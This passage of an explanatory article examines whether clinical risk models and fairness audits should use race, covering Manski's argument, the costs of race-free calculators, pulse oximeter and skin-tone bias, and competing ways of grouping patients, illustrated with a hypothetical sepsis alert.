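| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The model without race gave everyone the same compromise figure for family history. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and the model with race was better calibrated for both groups. If doctors offered screening to the half with the highest predicted risk, using race would send more Black patients for screening, while critics of race-based tools usually fear the opposite. AUROC hardly changed, so an auditor who compared only AUROC would have seen little difference between the models.

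Zink and colleagues argue that under-reporting of family history is an important part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, the same share that White participants reported, but only 5.9% knew of it and reported it. About 2.7% of those who reported none would then have one. Including them would raise that group's average risk by only 2%, which would lower the ratio from 1.74 to about 1.71, still far above the 0.98 found for Black participants. False reports, such as another cancer remembered as colorectal, would lower the ratio more. Chance may also contribute, because the 95% interval for Black participants runs from 0.72 to 1.29.

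The result held when the researchers changed how they coded "don't know", changed the definition of the outcome, and added education, income and insurance to the model. The cause of the calibration error is still partly unknown, but the error is a practical problem regardless. An audit by race would reveal it in a model that doesn't use race. Better family histories might eventually make race unnecessary as an input, and would also improve care for individual patients in a way that a racial adjustment can't.

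### Manski's argument for using race

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2022) makes a general argument against removing race and concludes that doing so would harm patients of all races. He assumes a doctor who wants the best result for each patient and knows the true risk for people with any given set of characteristics. The doctor should treat patients whose risk is high enough that the benefits of treatment exceed the harms. An extra characteristic that helps predict risk can improve some of these decisions, and it cannot make them worse on average because the doctor can ignore it.

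Removing race from a risk estimate can harm some patients in each racial group and help none. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 7.5%, and two groups are equally large. Among patients with one set of test results, the risk is 5% in group A and 9% in group B. Without race, the doctor estimates a risk of 7% for everyone and treats nobody, so patients in group B miss a useful treatment. Among patients with another set of results, the risks are 6% and 10%. The doctor estimates 8% and treats everybody, including patients in group A who are better off without treatment.

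Manski answers four objections:

- Critics say that race is a social category, not a biological one. He replies that a predictor doesn't have to be biological. Doctors use family history, which reflects shared surroundings as well as shared genes.
- In an influential 2020 article, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones asked whether a plausible causal mechanism justified each use of race. Manski says that prediction requires only a statistical association.
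- The same article warned that using race could perpetuate inequities. He replies that a doctor who does the best for every patient is already acting fairly.
- Some patients find the use of race offensive. Manski calls the fear behind this understandable, but says nobody knows how many people would still object if using race improved their care.

Manski's mathematical point is sound, but it depends on assumptions that do not hold in several of the cases in this field. One is that the model predicts the right thing. The care-management algorithm described earlier predicted cost, which was lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients. Adding race to that model would have improved its predictions of cost and pushed sick Black patients further down the list. Manski accepts that a badly chosen label is a serious problem, and he quotes advice from Obermeyer and colleagues to worry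 about the label more than the inputs. Even so, a hospital that does not trust a model's label still has a reason to keep race out of the model.

Manski also assumes that treating one patient does not affect another. This fails for kidney transplants, where moving one person up the list moves someone else down. He further assumes that the estimated risks are accurate, but the 2009 kidney equation overestimated Black patients' GFR in Inker's test data even though it used race.

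Other objections concern harms outside the individual decision. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the worry that using race as a predictor may make a social category look like a meaningful biological one. A doctor who sees race in every calculator might start to assume biological differences elsewhere. Manski challenges his opponents to explain why avoiding such harms is worth the loss in quality of care. Answering him requires knowing how large that loss is.

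### How much is lost in heart and cancer risk

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, estimated the loss for three diseases. For each disease, they made a version of an established calculator that no longer used race. They calculated each person's risk as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in turn, then averaged the four results, giving more weight to the races that were more common among people with the same other characteristics.

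Removing race distorted the risk estimates considerably but changed few decisions. The versions without race underestimated the risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people, and overestimated the risk of breast and lung cancer for Asian people. In the table, one unit of benefit is the value of correctly treating or screening one person who has or will get the disease.

| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
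|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for treatment or screening | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| People with the same decision either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Benefit of the version without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that a moderate change in the estimate does not affect their treatment decision. The people whose decision does change have a risk close to the threshold, where treatment does only slightly more good than harm. In the example above, a patient in group B with a risk of 9% loses 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015 units by going untreated. The largest loss for any racial group in the study was 17 units per 10,000 people.

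The loss from leaving out race grows when there is not enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. Coots and colleagues considered a case where only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, about a quarter of the total, could get cholesterol-lowering drugs. Using race then added about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533, an increase of 15%. Patients near the new limit have much more to gain from treatment, so they lose more from a wrong decision. The case for keeping race is therefore stronger for a programme with few places than for a cheap drug that any doctor can prescribe.

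These results support Manski's claim that removing race has a downside, but suggest that the downside is often small enough for other considerations to outweigh it. The results also depend on the generous assumption that the original calculators were accurate for every group. If those calculators were wrong about race, the true benefit of using it could be smaller or even negative. A developer who builds a new model without race can also add other inputs that make up for some of the loss.

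The PREVENT heart-risk equations, discussed earlier, take this approach. The physician LaShyra Nolen writes in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* that PREVENT replaced the 2013 equations in US guidelines in March 2026, and that it takes account of kidney health, diabetes and the patient's postcode. Nolen suggests that the science became more accurate once race was removed. But the developers also changed several other inputs and replaced data on people enrolled between 1968 and 1990 with data on some six million people. Comparing the old and new equations therefore cannot show which of these changes made the difference.

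A postcode is a partial substitute for race. If race was a proxy for neighbourhood poverty, adding the postcode should shrink any racial gap in calibration. If people of different races on the same street receive different care, a gap will remain. An auditor can test this by comparing calibration by race with and without the postcode. One model described earlier predicted death in hospital better for Black patients after its developers added social data, but adding income, education and insurance did not remove the difference that Zink and colleagues found. PREVENT does not use race as an input, and the Kaiser Permanente audit still found it poorly calibrated for some groups.

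### Skin tone as a measured cause

For some devices, the physical cause of a racial gap can be identified. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two in a different ratio from blood that doesn't, and the device uses that ratio to estimate the blood's oxygen level. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can distort the estimate.

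In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at almost the same time. They focused on readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure many doctors. In these cases, the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, for 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% from White patients. An AI model that uses oximeter readings can inherit the error even if race isn't one of its inputs.

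The study grouped patients by race because hospitals record race but seldom skin tone. This was enough to expose the problem, but race only roughly indicates skin tone. Suppose an oximeter misses low oxygen in 4% of light-skinned patients and 16% of dark-skinned patients. If 60% of one racial group and 5% of another have dark skin, an audit by race would find miss rates of 11.2% and 4.6%. That gap is 6.6 points, about half the true 12-point gap between skin tones. A coarse group such as "Asian", which includes people with very light and very dark skin, could hide most of the effect.

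AI models that diagnose skin disease have a similar problem, because the same condition can look different on light and dark skin. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published tests of three such models on 656 photographs of skin conditions, chosen to balance skin tones. The models performed worse on dark skin than on light skin. Further training on the balanced photographs closed much of the gap, which suggests that a lack of suitable examples was part of the cause. An audit by race could not have separated the effect of skin tone from that of other differences between patients, such as how advanced a disease was when they first saw a doctor.

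An audit by skin tone alone could also miss a gap caused by equipment, or mistake it for an effect of pigment. If a hospital with mostly Black patients uses older oximeters, all its patients will get less accurate readings, whatever their skin tone. An auditor who has data on both race and skin tone can compare racial groups among patients of similar skin tone. Any gap that remains needs an explanation other than skin tone.

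Measuring skin tone has its own difficulties. The most common scale in dermatology, the Fitzpatrick scale, sorts people into six types by how easily they burn and tan. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to choose doses of ultraviolet treatment, but auditors often use it to grade skin colour in photographs, which it was not designed for. The newer Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and covers dark skin in more detail. With either scale, two people can grade the same photograph differently, and random disagreements shrink a measured gap just as random errors in recorded race do.

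An instrument can replace the human grader. A colorimeter measures the skin's lightness, L, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its yellowness, b. Researchers combine them into the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan[(L − 50) / b]

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45°, which is classed as light under the usual cut-offs. If the lightness is 35 instead, the angle is −45°, which is classed as dark.

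The same formula is less reliable on an ordinary photograph. If poor lighting reduces the first person's apparent lightness from 65 to 55, the angle falls to 18° and the person moves from "light" to "tan". This error may not be random, because a badly lit photograph is also harder for a model to diagnose. Many of the model's mistakes would then be on misclassified patients, and the auditor would attribute a gap caused by lighting to skin tone. A colorimeter reading of the patient's skin avoids this problem. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that makers of pulse oximeters test them on people across the Monk scale and also measure the participants' skin with an instrument. Auditors who have only old photographs cannot take this measurement, so they need at least two independent graders and a check on image quality before they compare groups.

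## Arguments over which groups are medically meaningful

Skin tone, a gene variant or a blood protein can explain some racial gaps better than race does. Many gaps have no such measured explanation, so auditors still have to decide which groups to compare, and the researchers who advise them disagree. Some recommend grouping patients by self-reported race, and others by the suspected cause of the gap. Others would choose the aspect of race according to the question, or would not fix the groups in advance. Many writers support more than one of these views.

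### Grouping patients by self-reported race

One argument for auditing by race is that if employers, landlords and doctors treat people differently by race, the effects on health will also differ by race, and an auditor has to compare racial groups to measure them. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, accept this reasoning. Their report *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) describes race as a social construct with no biological basis, but concludes that researchers should keep collecting race data to examine health inequities and to meet legal requirements.

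Comparing patients by race can reveal problems that an auditor would miss by testing only for suspected causes. Researchers found the care-management algorithm's faulty label because they had compared Black and White patients.

Broad racial categories also carry a good deal of information about disadvantage. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of five ways to measure race. A self-reported measure with five categories explained more of the inequality in US income, housing and health than the other four.

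The National Academies committee warns against relying on self-reported race alone because it is a weaker guide to how others treat a patient.

### Grouping patients by the cause of the gap

In the early nineteenth century, people who lived on low ground caught cholera more often, and many observers blamed bad air. The physician John Snow traced the disease to contaminated water, which people on low ground drank more of. The National Academies committee uses this example to warn against treating race as a cause of disease. The example also applies to audits, since comparing people by altitude would have revealed the pattern, but finding out what to fix required comparing them by water supply.

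An earlier committee report, the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), applies similar reasoning to genetics. It advises researchers not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation, and to measure environmental exposures directly where they can. Race is a poor proxy for sickle cell trait, for example. The trait protects against malaria, so it is common where malaria has been common, and its carriers identify with various racial categories. An audit comparing Black and White patients would have carriers and non-carriers in both groups, whereas a blood test would separate them.

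Grouping by cause can also help patients whom a racial comparison would overlook. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) describes work on breast cancer prediction in which correcting poor performance in women with dense breasts also reduced the disparity for Black patients. Women of every race can have dense breasts, so the correction was not limited to one racial group.

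An auditor who groups patients by the cause of a performance gap, rather than by race, has to guess the cause and have data on it. Hospitals rarely record skin tone, unstable housing or years without insurance. Were and colleagues recommend always asking whether social data could supplement or replace race in a model, but add that simply discarding race can sometimes do more harm. And if the cause is how clinicians react to a patient's race, the auditor will still have to compare patients by race.

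### Choosing an aspect of race for each question

Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as a fixed attribute of a person. They describe it as a relation that depends on how people and institutions classify one another, so one person can have different races in different records. They adapt a table by the sociologist Wendy Roth that matches aspects of race to the outcomes each is suited to studying. Part of it appears here:

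| Aspect of race | Usual measurement | Suitable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | A form with set options | Disease rates, population statistics |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement | Discrimination, provision of health care |
| Reflected race | Asking people what race others think they are | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and facial features | Discrimination, provision of health care |

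An auditor who took this advice would first state how race might affect the result. If the concern is that staff dismiss some patients' reports of pain, observed race is a better measure than self-classification. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible. They support breaking down a system's results by race, provided that researchers explain the categories and whom the classification serves.

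They also recommend studying the process that produces inequality. Their example is a survey of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The survey found a serious problem without comparing error rates by race. Similarly, before calculating a model's sensitivity, a hospital could examine how doctors recorded the diagnosis.

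*Racial categories in machine learning*, the source of the proposal for "race-like" groups, presents race as a cycle. Society assigns people to racial categories and then sorts them into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. Unequal outcomes follow, and these make the categories look real. The proposal therefore starts from segregation, which researchers often measure with the dissimilarity index:

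D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ / W − bᵢ / B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the White and Black populations of neighbourhood i, and W and B are the totals. If a town has two neighbourhoods, and 80% of White residents but only 20% of Black residents live in the first, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. D is 1 when segregation is complete. Because the index requires racial labels, *Racial categories in machine learning* proposes replacing them with data on appearance, class and national origin. An algorithm would use these data to infer the groups that segregation has created.

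Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but reject the proposal to replace race with groups inferred by an algorithm. They argue that race already affects people's lives, so replacing it with something similar evades the problem. Groups based on where people live may also mean little in a court or a workplace. And people would interpret the new groups as races, as customers of genetic ancestry companies do with their results despite geneticists' warnings. These objections are especially strong in a hospital, where staff can see a patient's face but would not know which group the algorithm had inferred.

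Their own approach is hard to apply because few hospitals record observed or reflected race, and an auditor working from old records cannot collect that information afterward.

### Leaving the groups open

Mahamadou and colleagues argue that most audits assume researchers already know who is at risk. They reviewed 73 papers on fairness in health care AI from 2020 to 2024. Demographic groups appeared in 90% of the papers, socioeconomic groups in 19%, clinical groups in 14%, and groups based on institutions or equipment, such as the type of scanner, in 5%. No paper compared patients by disability or limited English proficiency.

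They also interviewed 28 people at Stanford, including patients, clinicians and developers, about three AI tools. The interviewers asked whether some patients might be more at risk of harm than others, and the answers pointed to 11 groups. Three examples show how specific the concerns were:

- LabAlert predicts which repeat laboratory tests are unnecessary. A clinician worried about patients who restart blood thinners after a bleed, because doctors want several more days of tests even if the results look stable.
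- HeartRead looks for a rare thickening of the heart muscle in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A developer pointed out that a healthy young Black athlete can have a recording that would suggest disease in someone of Northern European ancestry.
- SendOff predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician and a group of patients worried about people with limited English, who might misunderstand instructions about their medicines.

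Most of these people would not think of themselves as members of a group, and no standard form would identify them. Clustering algorithms also search for such patients, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

Evidence from breast screening supports looking beyond the usual categories. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a test of a system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The system performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups defined by features of the image or the disease, a problem that an audit by race alone would have missed.

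The Stanford interviews produced a list of concerns, but nobody measured whether the tools performed worse for these groups. One clinician couldn't think of any way LabAlert would be unfair to racial minorities, and doctors who used the care-management algorithm might have said the same about it. Interviews can therefore add groups to an audit by race, but replacing the audit with them is risky.

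### What scientific bodies and journals advise

The National Academies committee on genetics recommends choosing categories to suit the purpose of each study and applying them consistently to every participant. It would allow race as a variable in genetic analysis only in some studies of health disparities, where race may reflect a shared exposure to racism. Clinical care was outside the committee's remit, so its advice does not settle how a hospital should audit software.

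The broader report, released in October 2024 (Lowry, 2024, *New Report Calls for Changes to How Biomedical Research Uses Race*), does cover medical AI. The committee recommends that researchers test AI tools across a range of racial and ethnic groups and report the results. In one of its hypothetical examples, a biostatistician builds a risk calculator, finds that it works equally well without race, and leaves race out, but still compares its performance across racial groups, with multiracial patients as one of the groups.

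The committee also advises against relying only on the federal categories, merging groups just to gain statistical power, and putting people into a group called "Other" or "non-White". Keeping small groups separate makes them harder to audit. The National Academies suggest recruiting extra participants from these groups, but a hospital that audits an AI system on its own patients cannot do this.

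The committee suggests comparing the results of different ways of classifying multiracial patients when there is no clear reason to prefer one. It cites a study of men with HIV in which the difference in stigma between Black and White men was statistically significant under some classifications of multiracial men but not others.

Medical journals increasingly ask authors to explain their categories. The National Academies want journals to require a scientific reason for using race and an account of where the data came from. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, asks authors to state who determined participants' race and how, and to consider race alongside other social factors. Editors at The Lancet encourage reporting results separately by race and ethnicity to reveal health inequities.

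An editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* advises researchers to avoid race as a predictor unless they are explicitly studying race or racism, according to the AAMC Center for Health Justice's *Measure Racism, Not Just Race* (2026). This advice appears more restrictive, but it still allows fairness audits, which do not need race as a predictor.

### One sepsis alert, three possible causes

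Sepsis is a dangerous response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Suppose a hospital uses software to warn staff about it. Independent doctors review charts and find 1,000 patients who had sepsis, 600 of them White and 400 Black by self-report. The software missed 120 of the White patients (20%) and 128 of the Black patients (32%), a gap of 12 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18.

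Any of three faults could produce these numbers:

- Oximeter error: oximeters overestimate oxygen in dark skin, so the alert misses 40% of dark-skinned patients and 20% of everyone else. Of the Black patients, 240 have dark skin, and none of the White patients do.
- Late arrival: the alert looks for a decline from earlier readings, which patients who arrive very ill do not have. It misses 50% of late arrivals and 10% of others. In this case, 220 Black patients and 150 White patients arrived late.
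- A biased label: the developers trained the alert on recorded diagnoses, but doctors had recorded sepsis in only 66% of the Black patients who had it, compared with 90% of the White patients. The alert misses 15% of patients with a recorded diagnosis and 65% of those without one.

The table shows what each approach would be likely to find.

| Grouping | Oximeter error | Late arrival | Biased label |
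|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 12-point gap | 12-point gap | 12-point gap using the chart review, none using recorded diagnoses |
| Suspected cause | 20-point gap by skin tone | 40-point gap by time of arrival | Misleading 9-point gap by skin tone |
| Aspect of race chosen for the question | 20-point gap by skin tone | Reasons why more Black patients arrive late | 13-point gap by perceived race |
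| No groups fixed in advance | Probably nothing | A cluster of patients with few earlier readings | Nothing if the search uses recorded diagnoses |

An auditor who compares patients by self-reported race, using the chart review, will detect the problem in every case but cannot tell from that comparison which fault is responsible. If the hospital responded by lowering the threshold for Black patients, the alert would catch more of them, but it would still miss the 75 White late arrivals it missed before. It would also leave uncorrected the oxygen readings that doctors use in other decisions.

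Grouping patients by the suspected cause of a gap leads to a better fix if the auditor guesses the cause correctly. Suppose the label is at fault, but the auditor suspects the oximeters and groups patients by skin tone. All the dark-skinned patients are Black, so the alert misses 32% of them and 22.5% of everyone else. The hospital might buy new oximeters and find that the gap remains. To avoid this mistake, the auditor could compare Black and White patients with light skin, which requires data on both race and skin tone. The alert would miss 20% of both groups if the oximeters were at fault, but 32% of the Black patients and 20% of the White patients if the label were.

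An auditor who followed Hanna and colleagues would use perceived race to study the label, because doctors' perceptions affect their diagnoses. Suppose doctors perceived 40 of the 400 Black patients as being of another race, and the alert missed 20% of those 40. It would then have missed 120 of the other 360, or 33%. The gap would grow by only about a percentage point, but perceived race would matter more for groups whom staff often misclassify. In the late-arrival case, the same auditor would ask why patients came late. The reason might be distance, cost or bad experiences of care, and the hospital could act on it without changing the software. This investigation would take longer and need information that most medical records lack.

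A search without fixed groups would be best at detecting late arrival, since the record already includes the number of earlier readings. It would have difficulty detecting oximeter error, because a falsely normal reading looks the same as a true one unless the data also include blood oxygen tests. Interviews with nurses might reveal a different problem, such as patients needing an interpreter to describe their symptoms.

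Supporters of all four approaches can accept that another variable may explain a performance gap between racial groups, but they disagree about what difference that explanation makes.

### Whether an explained gap is still unfair

In the late-arrival case, the alert performs equally for Black and White patients who arrive at the same stage of illness. Someone who groups by cause could say that the alert treats similar patients alike but handles late arrivals poorly. Someone who groups by race could reply that late arrival itself results from unequal access to care, and that the alert worsens that disadvantage. The National Academies committee partly supports this reply by describing structural racism as a possible root cause of differences in social conditions.

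Both could support the same fix. Suppose nurses checked every late arrival for sepsis, and this cut the share of cases missed in that group from 50% to 25%. The overall miss rates would fall to about 14% for White patients and 18% for Black patients, and nobody would need to use race to decide whom to check.

A gap of 4.5 points would remain because more Black patients arrive late. An auditor concerned only with the software might not investigate that gap further, but one concerned with the hospital's treatment of Black patients would. Much of this dispute is therefore about who is responsible for the remaining gap. An audit can serve both purposes by reporting the gap among all patients and the gap among patients who arrived at the same stage.

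Hanna and colleagues also object to judging fairness by equal error rates, because they say it treats groups as interchangeable and ignores the hierarchy between them. By this reasoning, a 12-point gap that disadvantaged White patients would not add to the same history of unequal treatment as an equal gap in the other direction. An auditor would need to explain that history, because it can't be seen from the size of the gap.

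### Whether audits entrench racial categories

*Racial categories in machine learning* warns that using racial statistics makes race look like a natural property of individuals, even when the purpose is to reduce racism. US civil rights law, for example, had to rely on categories that earlier governments had used to subordinate people. The National Academies committee on genetics has a similar concern about "typological thinking", which includes the belief that people fall into distinct biological types. If a hospital reported every year that its sepsis alert missed more Black patients, without explaining why, some readers might conclude that sepsis is a different disease in Black people.

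But staff would still notice patients' race if a hospital stopped recording it. In the sepsis example, the hospital would know that the alert missed 24.8% of patients but could not detect a racial gap. The argument about entrenchment draws mainly on history and social theory, and it is hard to say how much one more audit would reinforce beliefs that are already widespread. The harm from missed sepsis is easier to measure, which favours keeping the racial comparison and presenting it carefully.

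*Racial categories in machine learning* suggests recording who assigned each racial label, when, and in what circumstances. The National Academies ask for similar details and warn researchers not to present race as the cause of a person's health. A hospital could therefore report that the alert missed 32% of patients who identified as Black, along with results by skin tone and time of arrival, instead of listing "Black race" as a risk factor for missed sepsis.
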